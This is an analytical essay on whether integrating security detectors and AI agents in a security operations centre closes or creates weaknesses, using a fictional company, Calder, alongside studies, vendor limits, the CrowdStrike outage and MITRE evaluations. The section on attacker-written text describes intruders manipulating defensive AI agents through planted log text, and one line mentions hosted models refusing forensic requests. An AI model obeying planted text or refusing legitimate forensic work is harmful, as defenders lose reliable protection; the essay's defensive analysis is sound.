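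The agents failed mainly because they did not disclose what they knew. When Li and colleagues made every agent post all its facts at the start, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 4% to 93%. A real detector cannot post gigabytes of logs, but a lighter procedure raised accuracy to 80%. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading answer might be wrong, then summed up the evidence before voting. Ordinary alerts should usually be easier, since the researchers built the tasks to mislead anyone who relied on the facts every agent had. But an intruder who leaves an innocent explanation where every agent will see it would create a similar situation.

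These results do not mean that a defender should always be a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using the same tools and computing budgets. The best kind of team outperformed a single agent by 81% on a financial task, while the worst did 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones. By the paper's measure, agents that worked independently amplified errors 17 times, compared with about four times when a central agent checked the work. None of the tasks involved cyber defence. Following one intruder from record to record is probably like the planning task, because each search depends on the last. Checking 50 unrelated alerts is easier to divide among agents.

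Dividing security work into roles has sometimes helped, as Wei and colleagues found. AIDA, the four-agent investigator that Tsegai and colleagues built, avoids much of the loss at handoffs by keeping a shared ledger of evidence that agents can add to but never overwrite. The ledger also distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.

On a subset of 300 alerts, the researchers removed AIDA's roles one at a time. The planning agent, deciding alone with the same search tool and ledger, missed four of 54 attack alerts and raised five false alarms. The full team also missed four but raised one false alarm, and it used more than five times as much computation. The sample was too small to show that the team was better overall, but the extra handoffs did not cause it to miss more attacks.

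### What an agent reads and what it forgets

An agent with access to every log still has to choose which records to read. Calder's endpoint detector alone processes a million events a day. If an agent can read 2,000 records during an investigation, it sees 0.2% of one day's events. It can use the log platform to count or sort the rest, but only if it thinks of the right query. To find an intruder who contacts five new machines a day, it has to query how many machines the account has contacted in a fortnight, and a single day's records give it no reason to do that.

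An agent also loses detail as it works. AIDA's planner sees its newest search results in full but only short summaries of earlier ones. Suppose Calder's agent first reads that the clerk's laptop shut down at six in the evening, and summarises this as "no malicious programs on the laptop". Several searches later, it finds a login from that laptop at 02:14. The contradiction would have exposed the thief, but the agent's summary left out the shutdown time. Integration has replaced the seam between the endpoint and identity detectors with a weak detector, since one agent had both facts and failed to connect them. The agent could recover by searching the endpoint records again, which a separate identity tool could not do.

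Adding reviewers does not help if they all rely on the same incomplete search. Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA on a second simulated attack, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. For the alert it missed, the planner searched for a web address that appeared only once in the attacker's scan. The search returned only the original alert. All three reasoning agents relied on this result and dismissed the alert, which made the miss a common-cause failure.

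Working products have limits of their own, some of which vendors publish. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* lists several:

- The agent automatically investigates alerts from a default list of log types, and customers can narrow the selection further.
- It ends an investigation early if its initial assessment classifies the alert as low risk.
- It has no queue, and it does not automatically analyse alerts beyond the customer's limit.

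This agent has no queue, so when alerts arrive too fast, it never investigates the excess unless somebody starts an investigation by hand, whereas an overloaded analyst would reach those alerts late. The limit can be low. According to Google Cloud's *Google Agentic SOC Trial details*, a trial that ended in June 2026 allowed up to 10 automatic and 10 manual investigations before an hour's wait. Calder's endpoint detector raises about 42 alerts an hour, so at 10 automatic investigations an hour the agent would examine fewer than a quarter of them. Customers can buy more capacity, but they still have to decide what happens to the alerts that exceed it.

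An alert may also lose information before an agent reads it. According to Google Cloud's *Understand service limits for Google SecOps*, the part of the platform that runs playbooks keeps only the first 500 events in an alert and may trim alerts larger than about 28 megabytes. The original logs may still contain the missing information, but an agent would need a reason to check them.

Most of these limits are reasonable compromises. By default, the triage agent waits five minutes for late records before it starts. The wait would lengthen Calder's fastest process from 18 minutes to 23, which would still be fast enough to stop a 30-minute attack, and it might prevent a wrong verdict. The documents describe boundaries that an intruder could exploit, which is weaker evidence than an actual intrusion that exploited them.

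### Text that the attacker wrote

An intruder can try to manipulate an agent through text in the logs, such as a file name, because a language model interprets what it reads, while a simple rule only compares the text with a pattern. Tsegai and colleagues warn that AIDA may decide wrongly when an attacker has influenced the evidence, and they recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

The underlying problem is older than AI. The network monitors that Ptacek and Newsham tested also had to interpret an attacker's traffic, and they could miss an attack if they were misled. An integrated agent could make the same mistake and then act on it, for example by releasing a machine that it should have kept isolated.

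Access to several sources partly protects the agent from misleading text. An intruder who controls a file's name does not usually control the identity service's record of where the login came from, so the agent can compare the two. A second agent that reads only the same text is less useful, because it may make the same mistake.

### Boundaries that integration leaves in place

Integration leaves some weaknesses in place. TechRadar's *The visibility gap holding back the agentic SOC*, a column by a manager at the network-monitoring company ExtraHop, points out that most agents rely on the same incomplete telemetry as the analysts before them. Organisations with poor telemetry, he writes, "simply automate their blind spots". The diagnosis is sound, though it benefits his employer, because an agent cannot read a mailbox log that the organisation never bought.

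Analysts also remain in control of "critical, high-impact actions" in Google's wording, as TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* notes, so the most important actions still wait for approval. That approval may become less independent. Calder's engineer used to read a case from an analyst who had looked at the alerts herself. If he now reads only the agent's summary, he can judge whether its argument is consistent but not whether the agent searched in the right place. To check that, he has to open the logs, and then the agent no longer saves him much time.

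The seam between Calder and its payroll supplier also remains. Relying on another company's model can add a new seam, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused its forensic requests.

### When everything depends on one system

Suppose each of Calder's four detectors is down on 1% of days, independently of the others. Calder could replace them with one platform that is also down on 1% of days.

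| | Four separate detectors | One platform |
|---|---|---|
| Days with at least one kind of detection missing | 3.9% | 1% |
| Days with all four missing | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| Average share of detection missing | 1% | 1% |

The average loss is the same, but integration replaces frequent small failures with rare total ones. An intruder who needs only the identity detector to fail does equally well either way. One who can use any gap finds an opening on fewer days under integration, while one who needs all four detectors to fail finds an opening on many more. The figure of 1 in 100 million is too optimistic for real detectors, which may share a network, an administrator or a list of known malware.

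Integration also concentrates authority. To investigate and contain attacks everywhere, Calder's agent needs permission to read every log, end any session and isolate any laptop. An intruder who steals an ordinary network detector's credentials might learn about traffic, but one who steals the agent's credentials could learn everything the defenders know and shut them out. Attackers already value such access. Volt Typhoon took over the systems that companies use to manage their machines, and in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* the attacking agent used a password it found in the defence's own logs.

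The best-known example of concentrated dependence is the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can observe programs and files across the machine, block malicious ones, and load early enough to catch malware that runs during startup. But a serious error in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

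CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the product. The company updates its detection patterns more often than the sensor's code. The definition of one type of pattern specified 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Tests and early updates did not reveal the problem because their patterns accepted any value for the 21st input. On 19 July, a new pattern required a specific value for that input. The program that checked updates was also written for 21 inputs, so it let the pattern through. The sensors then tried to read a value that did not exist, and the computers crashed.

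Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was available for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Withdrawing it did not restart the machines that had already crashed.

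This was an accident and a common-cause failure, in which one bad update disabled machines at many otherwise unconnected organisations. The mismatch resembles a seam because one part of the product lacked information about what another part supplied, but it does not meet the definition because there was no attack for the combined evidence and authority to stop.

The outage also did not result from companies merging their detectors. A company with separate network, identity and cloud products would still have lost its Windows machines if it ran the affected version of Falcon on them. Variety among the machines limited the damage. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected, because they do not use the file containing the bad pattern. The outage is therefore good evidence of how far a failure in a shared, highly privileged product can spread,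 but weak evidence about whether one company should combine its tools.

It also shows that a supplier can reduce the danger without breaking up its product. CrowdStrike sent out the pattern without a staged rollout. If it had updated 1% of those 8.5 million devices first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. The company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive updates.

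### Whether the new weaknesses are as bad as the old

Fewer handoffs may be easier to test. Calder has ten: four from its systems to the detectors, four from the detectors to the correlator, and one each into and out of the responder. An agent that could handle minor containment itself might reduce that to seven. Calder could replay an old attack against the agent every month and check whether it still finds the intruder. It could also do this with four vendors' products and two people, but someone would have to coordinate the test and wake the engineer.

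However, a customer can test only the handoffs it can see. The mismatch in Falcon was inside one vendor's product, and it still got past several layers of the vendor's testing. If an agentic SOC contains five agents, the customer may have replaced visible handoffs with hidden ones. But the vendor can fix a hidden handoff once for all its customers, while each company has to fix its own on-call arrangements.

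New weaknesses may also cost more to exploit. Attacking at night takes no special skill, but misleading an agent may require learning how it weighs evidence. An attacker can, however, reuse that knowledge against other companies with the same agent. Suppose it costs £100,000 to find a reliable weakness in an agent that 1,000 companies use, and £2,000 to discover one company's on-call arrangements. Integration has then made the attack 50 times as expensive for a spy who wants only Calder's files, but has cut the cost per victim from £2,000 to £100 for a criminal who robs all 1,000 companies. The strong form could therefore be false for the spy and true for the criminal, at least until the vendor fixes the weakness.

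Closing a seam doesn't have to create an equally large weakness elsewhere, and Microsoft could have closed the one Storm-0558 used between its identity and mail systems without doing so. Even when there is a trade-off, as in the nine-detector example, the loss on one kind of attack can be much smaller than the gain on another.

### How far the evidence supports each form

The weak form of the claim is true. Published limits on what an agent investigates already establish it, and the experiments on handoffs show further ways an integrated defender can fail. But almost any change to a defence can introduce new failures. The risk justifies keeping a backup, but is a poor reason to reject integration.

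The strong form has little support as a general claim. AIDA missed far fewer attack alerts than simpler methods with the same model and logs, so handoffs between agents do not have to lose what older handoffs lost. Single agents with all the facts also did far better than groups whose members each had only some of them, as an advocate of integration would predict. Sun and colleagues repaired their damaged messages by adding four items, and an attacker would probably find the repaired handoff harder to exploit.

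None of these experiments settles the question, because none included an attacker who studied the new arrangement and adapted to it. The alerts in AIDA's tests came from recorded attacks, and the agents in the other studies had no opponent. An adaptive attacker could find a weakness that a fixed test misses, so the improvements may be smaller in practice. The strong form of the claim may also be true at particular companies. If Calder bought an agent that could investigate only a quarter of its alerts and stopped paying the analyst who used to read the rest, its payroll files might well become easier to steal.

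## Joining the evidence while keeping the controls separate

"Integration" usually means pooling both evidence and authority, so that whoever judges a case can read what every part of the defence has recorded, and one part can carry out every response. A company could get much of the benefit of an integrated defender by pooling only the evidence, without giving one system so much power.

The difference matters most when an intruder takes over part of the defence. Someone who steals a login that can only read Calder's records learns what the defenders know, but cannot release an isolated laptop or lock out the engineer. Read access is still dangerous. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes a test in which CISA's red team read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed the attack. Calder should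 limit who can read the pooled records, and its responders need a way to talk outside the company's email.

| Seam | What would close it | Extra authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Between domains | Comparing both tools' records of the same account | None |
| Between time windows | Keeping a running total for each account | None |
| Information missing from an alert | Opening the full record behind it | None |
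| Between detecting an attack and stopping it | Letting a tool or person on duty take a limited action | Only for that action |
| Between organisations | Getting the warning to somebody who will act on it | None |

The fourth seam is an exception, because more evidence would not wake Calder's engineer. To close it, Calder has to move some authority to the person or system that receives the evidence at night, but it can keep the rest separate. That would still leave a handoff, so the response to a request to disconnect the file server may still be delayed.

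### Two SOCs under similar attacks

CISA attacked two organisations at the same time, using similar methods. Organisation A provided government services, and Organisation B was a water utility.

Organisation A had several SOCs and endpoint tools with no shared view of the attack. Thousands of false alarms, many rated more severe, hid the alerts the red team triggered. Analysts had no escalation procedure and little authority. They dismissed one genuine alert about a management server as a false positive because they could not identify the server's owner. The Hacker News reported in its headline that this organisation detected nothing, but eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that it received alerts and largely let the attack continue. Both can be true if the tools raised alerts and nobody recognised the attack.

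Organisation B isolated the first infected workstations within 2 to 20 minutes. CISA then had a trusted insider run the red team's program on an ordinary machine, to see what an intruder could have done after getting past that response. The team took over the organisation's accounts and reached a computer at the edge of the industrial network. That computer blocked outgoing internet connections, so the team could not control it remotely and did not enter the industrial systems. Organisation B benefited from both its fast response and a separate barrier that worked without any response.

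The two organisations differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure the value of shared evidence. CISA attributes the different outcomes to people and processes. It had reported similar problems after an earlier assessment of a federal agency, listing decentralised teams and bureaucratic processes among the things that had hindered the defenders (CISA, 2024).

### Repairing Calder's handoffs

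Calder can start by putting all its alerts into one format, with the same field names and time zone. Public standards such as the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework provide one. Calder also needs one identifier for each person and machine, and a record of which machine and user held each network address at any time. The network alert from the night of the payroll theft contained only two addresses, and the address record would connect it to the clerk.

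Each alert should link to the raw records behind it. An analyst who opens the foreign sign-in alert could then see the device, the browser and the clerk's earlier logins without Calder having to copy every login record to the log platform. The detector has to keep those records for at least as long as an investigation might last, because the link is useless once they are deleted.

Calder also needs a rule that raises the severity when weak alerts coincide. Suppose three detectors each independently raise a minor false alert about a given account on 2% of days. Across 400 accounts, that is an average of 24 alerts a day, too many to page anyone about. The new rule opens an urgent case when at least two of the detectors flag the same account on the same day.

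- Chance of a false case for one account: 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12% a day
- False cases across Calder: 400 × 0.0012 ≈ one every two days
- Attacks caught, if an attack sets off each detector half the time: 50%

If Calder required all three detectors to alert, false cases would fall to about one a year, but it would catch only one attack in eight. The figures also hold only if false alerts are unrelated. If one false alert made each of the others five times as likely, as might happen at month-end, Calder could get up to 2.4 false cases a day.

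Every handoff needs a named owner and a deputy. If the engineer and a deputy paged ten minutes later each independently sleep through one page in five, both miss it 4% of the time. Machines also need named owners, or analysts may dismiss alerts as Organisation A's did. OpenAI is making similar changes after the July intrusion, and plans to specify which teams must join a response and who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. It is also working on software that stops a test if the people it pages do not respond soon.

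Calder and its payroll supplier can agree to exchange indicators, details such as stolen account names or hostile addresses that help another defender recognise the same attack. The supplier would send them to an address that Calder's SOC watches, and Calder would confirm receipt. A monthly test message would show whether the contact had left. Calder would still decide whether to disable a login, so the supplier would gain no power over its accounts. Calder also has to verify the sender, because an attacker could send false warnings to get innocent accounts disabled.

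### What the redesigned defence would join

| Attack step | Joined after the redesign? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign sign-in, then a large download | Yes | Two detectors flag one account |
| Unfamiliar connection to the file server | Yes | Calder can trace the address to the clerk |
| Login from a laptop that is switched off | Only with an extra rule | Neither tool raises an alert |
| Five new machines a day for two weeks | Only with a running total | No single day triggers an alert |
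| Use of the supplier's stolen login | Yes, if the supplier notices the theft | The warning now reaches the SOC |
| Copying from a server that does not log file access | No | Blind spot |
| Administrator's account used from her own workstation | Probably not | The records look like her ordinary work |

Linking alerts cannot expose the third and fourth steps, because neither produces an alert to link.

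On the night of the theft, the new rule would have opened an urgent case by 02:40. The correlator could then have sent the identity service a request to suspend the clerk's account until the clerk reset the password. The thief kept copying files until 04:00, so the suspension would have prevented at least 80 minutes of copying, though the thief would still have had the files already taken.

The identity service would accept only this kind of request from the correlator, for ordinary staff accounts and at most ten times an hour. The correlator could not lift a suspension, disconnect a server or delete a record. An intruder who took over the correlator could read a great deal and suspend up to ten staff accounts an hour. The intruder could also suppress cases, so each detector should still be able to page the engineer directly about its most serious alerts.

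### Independence and isolation

OpenAI draws a similar lesson from the July intrusion. In its August 2026 report, it recommends protecting each security objective with several overlapping, independent controls across prevention, detection and mitigation, so that an attacker has to get past all of them at once. For Calder's payroll files, prevention might be a second login check on the file server, detection an alert about large downloads, and mitigation the power to suspend an account.

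OpenAI also warns that AI attackers may target the controls themselves, so the controls need protection too. It adds that several small, unrelated changes can combine over days or weeks to open a gap. It therefore recommends that organisations continually use their own AI agents to try to break their most important protections.

Controls can exchange information and still be independent. Two controls are independent if the failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail, and isolated if they exchange no information. Calder's identity and network detectors can share every finding and still be largely independent, as long as each has its own sensors, software and administrator. Two isolated detectors can still share a flaw, such as the list of known malware that both used in the earlier example.

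OpenAI's plans for its research network combine shared evidence with separate controls. All research environments will have a common baseline of monitoring, while high-risk tests will run behind two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and another in the wider cluster. The company is also building a tool that can halt tests across the whole organisation. This centralises some authority, but only for an action that staff can easily reverse. OpenAI has not yet published results showing how well these changes work.

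### Independent tools that fail together

Controls that look independent on a diagram may share a vendor, AI model, login system or data stream. If three controls each fail against 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, all three fail together against only 0.1%. Even a small overlap can remove most of that benefit.

- If their failures are unrelated, all three fail against 0.1% of attacks (0.1³).
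- If a shared fault disables all three against 2% of attacks, and their other failures are unrelated, all three fail against about 2.1%.

The shared fault makes a complete failure about 20 times as likely, although each control looks as good as before when tested alone. Adding a fourth control with the same fault would still leave about a 2% chance of complete failure. Calder would do better to find the fault and remove it from one of the controls.

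Separate tools can also share a weakness in how they detect attacks. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) presents figures from Picus Labs, part of a company that sells attack simulations. Defences blocked a well-known password-stealing tool 94% of the time when it used its most familiar method, but only 3% when it used another. Several products that recognise the familiar method could easily all miss the other.

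Pooling evidence can create a single point of failure. If every detector reads from the central log store, an intruder who corrupts the store blinds them all. Calder can avoid this by letting each detector read from its own source and sending copies to the store, although this means handling some data twice.

Complete independence is probably too expensive for a company of Calder's size, which cannot run two of everything. It could instead list the vendor, model, data source and administrator behind each control, and look for any that all the controls share. The most urgent dependency to fix is a responder's reliance on the company's login system to shut an intruder out of that same system.

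### Testing the whole chain

Calder can test its handoffs by staging a harmless attack and seeing whether the right person stops it in time. CISA's SILENTSHIELD exercises do something similar on a larger scale. According to CISA, the red team first imitates a state-backed intruder for a long period without warning, measuring how long it could stay in the network, and then works with the defenders.

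Suppose Calder runs ten staged attacks, with these results:

| Stage reached | Attacks, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A detector raised an alert | 9 |
| The correlator opened a case | 7 |
| The right person read the case | 4 |
| That person stopped the attack before the files left | 3 |

Tested alone, the detectors would score 90%, but the defence as a whole scores 30%. The biggest loss is between opening a case and somebody reading it, so Calder should repair that handoff before buying a better detector. Ten trials are enough to find a broken handoff but too few for a precise score, because the defence's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

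Some exercises should take place at night or at weekends. Calder should also stage harmless events, such as a clerk signing in while travelling, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by suspending every user.

Cyberbit (2026), which sells training exercises, reports results from more than 1,600 team exercises and training cycles. The median time to detect an attack was 62 minutes, and the first response took another 71. Median detection times ranged from 23 to 169 minutes across organisations and types of exercise, so the overall median is a poor guide to any one team's performance. Because the exercises ran on Cyberbit's own platforms, they are better evidence of how people perform under pressure than of whether an organisation's own alerts reach its staff.

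### What MITRE's evaluations measure

The best-known public test of detection products is ATT&CK Evaluations, run by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE's staff imitate a known group's attack step by step. For each step, they record whether a product detected it and how well its output described what was happening. MITRE publishes these records without scores or rankings.

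The 2025 round imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that abuses logins and cloud services, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. MITRE (2025) describes it as the first round to include an attack on cloud infrastructure. *EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, counted only detections that showed the attacker's aim or technique and didn't require changing settings during the test.

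| Scenario | Steps | Detected by the median product |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered Spider | 62 | 21 |
| Mustang Panda | 28 | 19 |
| Both | 90 | 33 |

The scenario medians do not sum to the overall median because a product can rank differently in each scenario. Three of the eleven products detected 89 or 90 steps with no false alarms, and the weakest detected ten. One product detected 23 steps of the Mustang Panda attack but none of the Scattered Spider attack, a difference that is not visible in its total.

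Vendors' own summaries can look much better. Sophos advertises 100% detection and says in a footnote that the figure comes from the run with configuration changes. That run shows what the product can do after someone has adjusted it for the attack, which is useful to customers whose staff can make such adjustments. IT-Administrator calls the evaluation an open-book test because MITRE names the attackers months ahead. Preparing for those attackers probably helps vendors, although MITRE's technical lead, Lex Crumpton, said in a Dark Reading interview reposted by MITRE that they do not know which techniques from the published list her team will choose.

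The round also tested whether products could block attacks before the intruder stole credentials or gained lasting access. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that devices without security software were a blind spot for many vendors. In a test containing only harmless activity, three products blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another test, in which the attacker changed how login systems trust one another, because the attack was hard to tell from legitimate administration, a difficulty that also helped Volt Typhoon.

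MITRE tests each vendor's products in a network that MITRE builds. A customer's network also has old systems, years of exceptions and products from rival vendors. The test doesn't cover the seams between those products, or the customer's staff and settings. Target, for example, had switched off automatic blocking, and with that setting off a product will block nothing, even if it blocked every attack in MITRE's evaluation.

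Participation has also fallen, from 30 vendors in 2023 to 11 in 2025 (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*). Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne withdrew from the 2025 round, so buyers cannot use it to compare some of the largest suppliers.

Other testers are moving closer to testing the whole chain. AV-Comparatives (2026) distinguishes immediate alerts from records that an analyst has to search for, and considers how much effort it takes to reconstruct the attack. But it switches prevention off and names only the products that pass. SE Labs, a British testing company, is running a programme called PIVOT that follows complete attacks and distinguishes products that interrupted an intruder from those that raised an alert while the intruder moved on. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027. However, PIVOT tests vendors'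 products in a London laboratory, so Calder would still have to run its own test of whether its engineer answers a page at three in the morning.
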